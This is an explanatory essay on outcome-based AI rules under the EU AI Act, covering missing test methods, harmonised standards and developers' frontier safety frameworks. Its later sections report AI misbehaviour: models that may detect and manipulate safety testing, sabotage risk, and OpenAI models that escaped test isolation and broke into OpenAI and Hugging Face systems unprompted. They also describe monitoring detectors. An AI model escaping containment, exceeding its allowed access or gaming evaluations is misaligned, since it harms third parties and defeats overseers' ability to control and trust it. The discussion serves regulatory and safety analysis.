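# Outcome-based AI rules and the missing methods for proving compliance

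## What an outcome-based rule is and what it takes to prove compliance

An outcome-based rule is a legal rule that states a result and leaves the means to whoever must achieve it. The usual example is a limit on factory emissions, which the factory's owners may meet with any equipment they like. Governments have long regulated cars, chimneys and medicine bottles this way, and they now do the same with artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in almost every part of the economy, requires some systems to be accurate, robust and open to effective human oversight. The Act contains no procedure for checking whether a particular system meets these requirements, and for many systems there is no agreed procedure elsewhere. People disagree about who should close this gap between what the law requires and what anyone can show.

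### Three kinds of rule

Much of the vocabulary here comes from Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted rules by the point at which the government steps into a firm's work: when the firm plans, when it acts, or when its output reaches the world. A rule aimed at the acting stage is prescriptive. It fixes the design or the technique, as when a regulator requires a particular filter on a chimney. An outcome-based rule applies to the output, however the firm got there. A process-based rule applies to the planning: the firm must look for hazards, write procedures, train its staff and keep records, but the rule does not fix the result. (Coglianese and Lazer's own names for the three are "technology-based", "performance-based" and "management-based".)

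Coglianese and Lazer's best example of a process-based rule is food safety. American meat inspectors judge carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to identify the points in production where they could control contamination, set their own limit for each point, monitor it, and correct and record any breach. Coglianese and Lazer argue that rules like this can work well where firms differ a lot and where regulators have trouble measuring the output.

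Outcome-based rules also vary in breadth. In a slide presentation on regulatory design, Coglianese separates rules that target one specific cause of harm from "general duty" rules that target the harm as a whole. For example, "stop within 70 metres" is narrow and "be safe" is broad. Broader rules are harder to evade, but compliance with them is much harder to test.

Regulators have good reasons to avoid prescriptive rules for a technology that changes every few months. Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Leashes, not guardrails* that a regulator who prescribes a design has to know in advance which design is right, but developers usually know more than the regulator, and AI systems differ widely in how they work and what people use them for. One of their examples is a ban on racial variables in AI models. Under such a ban, a model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes that correlate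 with race, and the ban may keep developers from finding this out. An outcome-based rule against discriminatory results would also cover discrimination through zip codes, and it would apply to next year's model without amendment.

However, Coglianese and Crum prefer process-based rules to outcome-based ones for AI in general. They think uniform performance tests also fit AI badly, because the outputs of concern may be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. They make an exception for narrow uses such as AI-assisted braking, which can take the same test as any other braking system. They read the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (such as those for hiring or biometric identification) as largely process-based already. That seems right for Article 9, which requires providers to run a risk management system throughout the product's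 life. (The Act uses "provider" for whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.) It fits Articles 14 and 15 less well, because they specify results. A provider could carry out the steps of Article 9 in good faith and still sell a system that doesn't achieve those results.

### What makes a result provable

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns that outcome-based rules work poorly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor the performance in question. Taken apart, that comes to four things a rule needs before anyone can prove compliance with it:

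- a defined property, so that everyone means the same thing by the result;
- an acceptable level, which is the pass mark: how much error, failure or risk the rule allows;
- a test method, meaning a procedure that different competent people can repeat with similar results to see whether the product reaches that level;
- a checker with enough access to run the test, or to verify that someone else ran it properly.

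Regulators have got outcome-based rules wrong even for simple products. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), also by Coglianese, collects several cases. American rules once required child-resistant medicine containers but did not require that adults be able to open them, so frustrated adults left the bottles open and children got at the pills. The regulators had defined the wrong property. Early air bag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed endangered children and smaller adults. Volkswagen evaded the American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. In that case the property, the level and the test all existed, but the checkers did not see what the cars emitted on the road.

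### A complete case: car brakes

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), the passenger-car braking rule of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, has all four elements. It begins with a general duty. The brakes must halt the car "safely, speedily and effectively", whatever its speed and load and on any slope. On its own this is no more testable than anything in the AI Act. An annex then turns it into a number. If *v* is the test speed in kilometres per hour and *s* the stopping distance in metres, the car must achieve

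$$s \le 0.1v + 0.0060v^2$$

From 100 km/h that gives 10 + 60 = 70 metres. Both terms have a physical reading. A car covers 0.1*v* metres in 0.36 seconds at its starting speed, so the first term amounts to an allowance for the brakes to take hold. The second is the distance the car needs at a constant deceleration *a*:

$$\frac{(v/3.6)^2}{2a} = \frac{v^2}{25.92\,a}$$

If *a* is 6.43 metres per second squared, this comes to 0.0060*v*². The annex lists the same figure beside the formula as the minimum average deceleration.

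The test method is just as exact. The tester measures from when the driver begins to press the pedal until the car stops. The brakes start at between 65 and 100 °C, the tyres are cold, the road is level and grips well, and any wind is too light to affect the result. The driver may press with a force of 65 to 500 newtons. The car must stay inside a lane 3.5 metres wide and must not lock its wheels above 15 km/h. The tester runs the test with the car fully laden, then unladen. In a further test, the driver heats the brakes by applying them 15 times in quick succession, after which they must still reach at least 60 per cent of their cold performance.

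The manufacturer gives a representative car to a technical service, the body that conducts the tests. The national approval authority may add tests. It can also inspect the controls at the factory, normally every two years, and can withdraw the approval if production cars do not match the approved type.

These trials do not strictly prove that a car meets the general duty, since a stop on a level road does not show that the car will stop well on every slope at every speed. The annex sets out a limited set of trials that governments have agreed to accept as proof. Where they have not agreed on a test, UNECE relies on documents and negotiation, and the braking rule looks much more like AI law. For electronic brake controls, a footnote requires the manufacturer, "until uniform test procedures have been agreed", to give the technical service an analysis of possible failures and their effects,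 which the two then discuss and agree on.

### Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, as amended, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (text reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The Act only partly defines the properties to be measured. For a system that matches faces, accuracy can mean the share of correct matches. Robustness is less precise, because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from contact with people and other systems, and these cannot all be listed. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of performance but does not give a number. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic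 thresholds fixed in advance, but the Act contains no values for them. The same article requires measures such that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges it. The Act also lacks a test method. Article 15 has the European Commission encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies, which suggests that lawmakers knew the methods did not yet exist.

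Only the checker is reasonably well established. If a national authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must demonstrate conformity and hand over the documents and logs it holds. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, also lets the AI Office, part of the Commission, order access to the systems it supervises. But access is of limited use without an agreed test and a pass mark to compare the result with.

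Compliance with Article 14 is even harder to prove. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, override it, and stop the system. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but whether someone remains aware depends on the state of mind of an employee at the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), perhaps on the two-hundredth routine case of the day. Article 14 sets no standard for oversight beyond "effectively" and a requirement that the measures be commensurate with the risks. Unlike Article 15, it has no clause on developing measurement methods. The inspector would also need to watch people at work, since the provider may leave some of the oversight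 measures to the deployer.

One paragraph of Article 14 avoids these problems because it is prescriptive. With remote biometric identification, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police and border uses. The system's logs must identify who confirmed the match, so an authority can check compliance by reading them. But an authority cannot tell from the logs whether two people clicking "confirm" amounts to effective oversight.

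Neither article applies yet. Both are due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The recitals of the amending regulation mention delays in preparing standards, the documents that were supposed to give providers their technical solutions.

### The ban on non-consensual intimate images

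A newer ban in the same regulation has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. A provider also breaks it if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse that comes to light. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of such output.

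Take a company with a general image generator and ordinary, decent safeguards. What would it have to show?

Recital 12 describes a realistic depiction in unusual detail, so a tester would know what to look for. A depiction is realistic if the person's face, voice or body appears in a credible way, however odd the setting. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban. Consent is harder to test because it is not visible in the image. A tester who works with consenting volunteers produces images that the ban does not cover, and has to infer from them whether the system would produce such images of people who have not consented.

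If the company's staff make 10,000 attempts to extract a forbidden image and three succeed, the company can't tell whether that is a sufficient reduction, because neither the article nor the recital contains a rate. There is also no standard set of attempts. The company has to account for foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways around its safeguards, and two honest testers could easily draw up different lists and get different rates from the same system. Recital 12 names measures that could count as safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training (teaching the model to decline such requests), content filters and abuse detection. Adopting all of them gives the company some evidence that it is in line with the state of the art, but no evidence that the measures work.

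Breach is easier to prove than compliance here. An app that its makers sell for undressing people in photographs falls under the ban by its purpose, and a general image generator with no safeguards would fail within a few attempts, which any inspector with an account could repeat. So the ban already has some force. It is harder to apply to systems with real safeguards and a small failure rate, where the outcome depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Coglianese lists that burden among the features that make outcome-based rules differ in their effects. To fine the company behind such a system, an authority has to find that the safeguards were inadequate, but neither the authority nor the company has a defined threshold for adequacy.

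### Two ways the gap can end

One possible result is checkbox compliance, in which a provider produces the required documents without evidence that it achieved the intended outcome. Under the AI Act, for example, providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, but where no test exists, they can fill it with descriptions of procedures and filters. The other possible result is an unenforceable duty, a legal duty whose breach no authority could prove with the methods and access it has. A single provision can lead to both results if the provider's documentation is complete and the authority has no means of finding fault with it.

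Proposals for supplying the missing methods differ mainly in whom they would make responsible. The AI Act relies on standards bodies to write methods for all providers to use. Some would instead have developers write and publish their own tests, since they know their models best. Others would have a public authority set the test and approve the product before sale, as governments do with cars. A fourth proposal is for outside auditors and public test institutes to check the evidence, whoever produced it. Still others think the law should impose only duties that an inspector can verify.

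## Standards bodies should supply the method: the EU AI Act

Where the AI Act requires a result, the European Commission asks expert committees at standards bodies to specify how a provider can achieve it and show that it has. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration, traces this arrangement to the "New Approach" of 1985. Under that approach, EU laws on products such as toys and lifts set short, general safety requirements, and voluntary standards provide the technical detail.

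The AI standards come mainly from CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in which experts from industry, universities and civil society draft the standards.

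### The case for dividing the work

A parliament can require a hiring tool to be robust, but it is badly placed to decide how many altered CVs to test, what counts as an alteration and how far the scores may move. The people who know such things mostly work in companies and laboratories. Their agreement is also useful evidence, because a test that rival firms, academics and consumer groups all accept is probably neither absurdly strict nor too weak to be useful.

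Standards are also easier to change than laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. A standards committee can replace an outdated test without amending the Act. Because the standards are voluntary, a provider with a better method can use it if it is willing to defend that method on its own, whereas prescriptive rules would require the prescribed method.

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue for shared standards mainly because they make proof of compliance comparable. Without them, each provider would have to invent its own proof, and assessors would have little to compare it with. They want standards to break each legal requirement down into tasks, documents and checks. For robustness, that means test suites, models of how the system can fail, and acceptance criteria. A committee that supplied all this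 would give AI roughly what the annex to the brake regulation gives cars.

### How a standard gets its legal force

So far, EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard to have completed the full standardisation process. It covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal system of responsibilities, procedures and records.

The process starts with a standardisation request, in which the European Commission names the legal provisions that need support and sets a deadline. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, from risk management and data quality to human oversight, accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 then writes the drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not take part in the drafting. The drafts use a controlled vocabulary in which, as Bisconti and Galisai explain, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An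 annex maps the clauses to the law's provisions, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping.

A finished draft carries the prefix "prEN" and goes out for public enquiry, which is open to all national members and other interested parties. The national members then normally hold a formal vote, and if they approve the text, CEN and CENELEC publish it. The Commission reviews the published standard against the law and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Only a cited standard carries a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat a product that follows the standard as meeting the matching legal requirements unless they can show otherwise.

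Sources disagree about the date of EN 18286 because the standard was published in July 2026 but has had legal effect only since October. BSI, the British standards body, announced the standard's publication on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives October as the month of publication. The Commission cited the standard that month, and the citation took effect on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

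The scope of that presumption is less clear. A recital in the European Commission's revised request describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15, but quality management falls under Article 17. The 2026 amendments refer to a presumption for the part of the Act that includes both those articles and Article 17. The second reading seems closer to what the legislators now intend. On either reading, following EN 18286 does little to prove that a system is accurate, robust or open to effective oversight.

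The presumption also shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which the Commission says have "to disprove conformity". That is fair where a standard contains a precise test, because an authority can rerun the test. But if a standard only describes a procedure, a provider gets the presumption just by following it, and an authority that suspects poor performance has no agreed measurement for rebutting the presumption. A weak standard could therefore leave an authority worse off than no standard.

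### Who does the checking

A conformity assessment establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The Act lists eight groups of high-risk uses. In seven of them, which include education, hiring, credit scoring and border control, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and nobody outside the company has to examine the system before it goes on sale. The provider confirms that its quality management system complies with Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented.

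The eighth group is biometric systems, which identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. Their assessment can involve a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may either assess its own system or use a notified body. If the standards do not exist, it must use a notified body.

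AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, is assessed under those laws, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards, or their official substitute, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If those requirements applied today, no manufacturer could meet this condition.

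Without standards, a company that sells face recognition must therefore pay for an outside assessor, who has no agreed test either, while a company that sells a hiring tool still assesses itself against a test and pass mark it chooses.

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications as a substitute for harmonised standards. These are technical rules that carry the same presumption of conformity. The Commission may adopt them only if two conditions are both met. First, the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, failed to deliver what it asked for or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal cites no suitable standard and none is likely to appear there within a reasonable time. A provider that departs from common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

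Common specifications are a sensible remedy when a standards committee is slow or deadlocked. They help much less when nobody knows how to measure the property, because Commission officials would lack a test too. In July 2026 the legislators named both standards and common specifications among the things that were late.

### Three years of delay

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. The committees missed it, and the Commission revised the request in June 2025. The Parliament's research service gives the new deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give it as August 2026. The committees missed both dates. By August 2026 they had published only one of the requested standards, EN 18286.

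In autumn 2025 the two organisations tried to speed up the work. On 30 September their technical board stopped registering new AI projects that the Commission had not asked for, and tied the pause to the public enquiry on the requested standards (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation). Two weeks later they took a bigger step, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard would skip the formal vote if the result of its public enquiry was positive. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

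When a standard skips the vote, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If someone points out during the enquiry that a test is easy to pass for the wrong reasons, the first edition can still include that test. The Commission's review before citation is then the main safeguard. Skipping the vote also weakens the argument from consensus, one of the better reasons to trust the committee.

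The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In the proposal that became the amending regulation, the European Commission (2025) proposed tying the start to the readiness of standards and other support. The duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that the support was available, and no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council dropped this condition and made the two deadlines the start dates.

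The Commission's version would have lowered the risk of duties starting before anyone had a way to meet them. But it would also have let a committee's timetable influence when the law takes effect, and that committee includes experts from the companies the law regulates. Fixed dates remove the incentive to work slowly, but the duties will start in December 2027 whether or not the methods exist. The amending regulation instructs the Commission to have support in place "in due time" but sets no consequence if it does not.

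EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed reforms in October 2026 to make European standard-setting faster in general. In a November notice, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the AI standards are developed.

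### What the standards require

Late standards would still close the gap if they contained the missing tests and pass marks, but EN 18286, the first to arrive, was never likely to contain them. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation, which fits the process-based duty in Article 17. That duty least needed a new test method, because an assessor can check whether a company has a procedure for handling incidents and whether staff follow it.

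Article 9 leaves open who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, has to settle it. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version that went out for enquiry in May 2026, assigns that judgment to the provider. The provider first adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable and derives criteria from it. It then identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the results with its criteria. The provider adds controls where a risk is too high, then evaluates the remaining risks individually and then as a whole. The scope clause requires the criteria to be objective, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

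The draft's chapter on testing covers the test plan, trials in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. In the test plan, the provider describes what it wants to find out, how and when. The provider therefore designs the test as well as setting the pass mark. Two companies with similar hiring tools could set quite different limits on wrongful rejections, document them properly, and both follow the standard. The brake regulation, by contrast, sets the stopping distance that carmakers must meet.

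The draft AI standard borrows part of its vocabulary from EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which likewise leaves acceptable levels to the manufacturer. The medical standard works reasonably well because separate standards for particular kinds of equipment set actual limits, for instance on how much electric current may leak through a patient. The AI draft allows for other standards or regulations to require specific methods for particular systems, but for most AI systems those documents do not exist yet.

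Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists the committee's major projects as of July 2026. Set against the ten areas in the Commission's request, they look like this:

| Area | Main European document | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Data quality | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias | Drafts |
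| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | Draft |
| Robustness | No separate title on the list | – |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

By July 2026, no major European project had robustness in its title. Portail Qualité had earlier listed prEN 18229-2 as a draft on accuracy and robustness, but by July that number belonged to a draft on transparency. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, which JTC 21 could draw on. They are also working on evaluation methods for language processing and on performance measurement for classification and recommendation.

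Some of these projects may well produce proper test methods. The computer vision draft is about how to evaluate accuracy, and the bias draft covers measures as well as requirements. But a provider would still lack a pass mark. Two laboratories could agree that a system gets 94 per cent of cases right without knowing whether that is enough.

Logging is the easiest area to standardize. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard could specify the fields of a log: inputs, outputs, model version, the time, and any action the system took through other software. An assessor could then check whether a log contains each field. For human oversight, they suggest interfaces that let operators inspect the main variables behind a decision, override it and record what they did. An assessor can check for these features too, but this would confirm only that operators had the means to intervene, not that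 they had the understanding and alertness that Article 14 also calls for.

Providers have a second way to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that falls under that Act and meets its conditions counts as meeting those requirements. This helps with the paperwork, but providers still have to prove that they meet the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions.

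### Where the pass marks are supposed to come from

prEN 18228 contains no levels. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general standard for AI cannot contain meaningful ones, because the tolerable error depends on the use. A miss rate that is fine for moderating online comments could be disastrous in a system that helps diagnose disease. They propose two layers of standards. General standards would define the families of tests, the documents and the duties that apply to all AI. Sector standards would add pass marks to those tests for particular uses. In their example, a clinical triage tool would have to reach a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) at stated rates of disease.

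Suppose a clinical standard required a sensitivity of at least 90 per cent. A laboratory tries a tool on *n* patients who have the disease, and the tool flags a share *p* of them. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the tool flags 93 of 100 patients, the interval runs from 88 to 98 per cent, so the true figure could easily be below the 90 per cent pass mark. If it flags 372 of 400, the score is still 93 per cent, but the interval runs from 90.5 to 95.5 per cent and the tool passes. A usable standard has to specify whether the score alone or the whole interval must clear the pass mark. The general layer can supply that rule, and the clinical layer can supply the pass mark. With both in place, compliance with this part of Article 15 would be about as provable as a stopping distance, at least for patients who resemble the ones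 in the test.

The two layers are the best version of the standards approach. They also partly answer the common objection that the Commission ordered standards for things that have no state of the art. A standard normally records what engineers already know how to do. The risk management draft defines the state of the art as based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience", with a note that research still at an experimental stage need not count. Much of AI evaluation is at that stage. Bisconti and Galisai concede most of the facts behind the objection. They describe evaluation practice as immature and acknowledge that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, that benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching, and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance.

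They reply that standards can work with uncertainty instead of waiting for it to go away. Two runs of a test can produce different outputs as long as the measured property stays stable. A standard could have laboratories fix the software versions and random seeds for a baseline measurement, then vary the conditions in controlled ways and report how much the result changes. It could require providers to supply a packaged test environment so that outsiders can repeat the test. It could also require a library of stress tests for attacks and misuse, updated as new threats appear. Where nobody knows the right threshold, it could require release in stages, starting with a few users, with monitoring for early signs of trouble.

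Much of this is convincing. Repeatable measurement is useful even without a pass mark, because it lets an authority compare products and notice when an update makes one worse. Bisconti and Galisai claim little more than that for their proposals, which they say do not "solve AI safety in the abstract". But under the presumption of conformity, a provider that meets the standard is treated as having achieved the level the law requires. If the standard consists of repeatable measurements and limits that providers choose themselves, meeting it can show that a provider measured carefully, but it would legally count as showing that the system is robust enough.

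Much therefore depends on sector-specific standards, and work on them has barely started. The 2026 amendments tell the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act with the EU's existing product laws "without undue delay". These are supposed to build on harmonised AI standards already cited in the Official Journal, but so far only one has been cited. Medical devices, lifts and similar products have experienced committees and a tradition of numerical limits. But the new request does not cover hiring, education or credit scoring, where the duties start eight months earlier than for those products, providers assess themselves, and there is no established figure for how many good applicants a tool may wrongly reject.

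## Developers should write and publish their own tests: frontier safety frameworks

For general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini, the Commission had not requested a standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The methods in use come mostly from the companies that build the models. Since 2023 the largest of these companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that describe which severe risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of danger. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at any given time. Supporters of this approach want the law to build on these policies. Developers would write their own tests, the law would require them to publish those tests, and legislators would settle the details once they know what works.

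### Why leave it to developers

Coglianese and Crum's point that developers usually know more than regulators applies most strongly here, because some checks can only be done inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word) it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look at the whole sequence of actions. A standards committee would have struggled to specify such a system in advance, and it couldn't test a design without access to the model.

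Companies can also correct their mistakes quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. Readers of the February version noticed that one threshold, compressing two years of AI progress into one year, could refer to either the models' abilities or the researchers' productivity. A corrected version took effect 37 days later, according to Anthropic's log (2026). By comparison, the EU's standards bodies took three years to publish their first AI Act standard.

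Publication also lets good practice spread. Google DeepMind was the third company to adopt a framework, in May 2024, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Outsiders can now see which companies have left something out, and legislators can choose among practices that companies have tried. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience, and strengthening the rules as the models improve.

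But a practice can spread because it is easy to adopt. All twelve policies in METR's comparison cover accountability and how the company updates the policy. Only eight contain conditions for halting development, and only seven cover elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance during a test. Without that effort, a model may score low on a dangerous task that it is able to do.

### From a named risk to a decision

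Frameworks use different terms but follow much the same steps. The developer names the risks it will track. For each risk, it describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. It then tests new models against the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer adds safeguards, and senior staff decide whether these are good enough to go ahead.

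OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It has two thresholds: "High", for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical", for models that could open up new ones. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership makes the decision.

Each step takes a lot of judgment, as the rules on biological weapons show. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The threshold specifies the attacker and the task, but not how much help is significant. Developers can't test the whole task directly, because that would mean asking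 volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitutes: exam questions about laboratory work, probing of the model by biologists, and trials that compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who have only the internet.

Anthropic first acted on a threshold of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could give so much help, though it had not established this, so it applied a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). In its current policy, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least that strong. These include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model.

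The policy also says what these protections should achieve. A developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. The word "significantly" appears in both the threshold and the standard for the protections, and Anthropic decides what it means in each.

A higher threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who can design new weapons of this kind. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer have safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. Its own plan is more modest and calls for protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use. Anthropic writes that it expects to meet its recommendation for the lower threshold, but it makes no such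 prediction for the higher one.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began monitoring every use of the model with tools and required its strictest security for the model's training and testing, which put a significant number of workloads on hold until engineers had upgraded them. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for the release in response.

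So the threshold changed the company's behaviour before the evidence was complete. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

### What developers concede about their tests

Anthropic is fairly frank about the weakness of its methods. It writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore took the sensible step of publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy would have required only above the threshold.

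The newer version of this threshold contains actual numbers, but they only help so much. One way to reach it is for AI progress to run at double its normal speed. Anthropic gives an example in which, over a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together that is a ninefold gain. Twice the speed means fitting two such years into one:

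$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

An 81-fold gain in one year would therefore count. But Anthropic also has to compare the pace with what it would have expected without significant help from AI, and judge whether it is "plausible" that automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, caused much of the doubling. The gain is easy to compute, but the comparison requires estimating how fast the field would have moved without AI systems doing research, and nobody has a test for that.

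A company can even set itself a duty that it cannot show it has met. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for tests with a safety buffer, set at a sixfold scale-up, so that a warning would come well before a model became dangerous. When Anthropic reviewed its first year in 2024, it found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal and rewrote the policy to allow more flexibility.

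During internal tests of hacking ability in 2026, OpenAI's models got past the barriers isolating them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. After the accident, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and test runs that used tools. A framework that controls only the release of models would not cover this kind of harm, because the danger came from the test itself. OpenAI now wants an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

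Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which the company makes itself. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published terms, the company acknowledges in its framework that some of its monitoring tools are still in development.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic gave up its firmest promise when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.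 It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

The same rewrite requires Anthropic to disclose more. The company must publish Risk Reports on its models' abilities, the safeguards and the overall risk, and it aims to have outside experts review these reports. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, although these goals are "not hard commitments". In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

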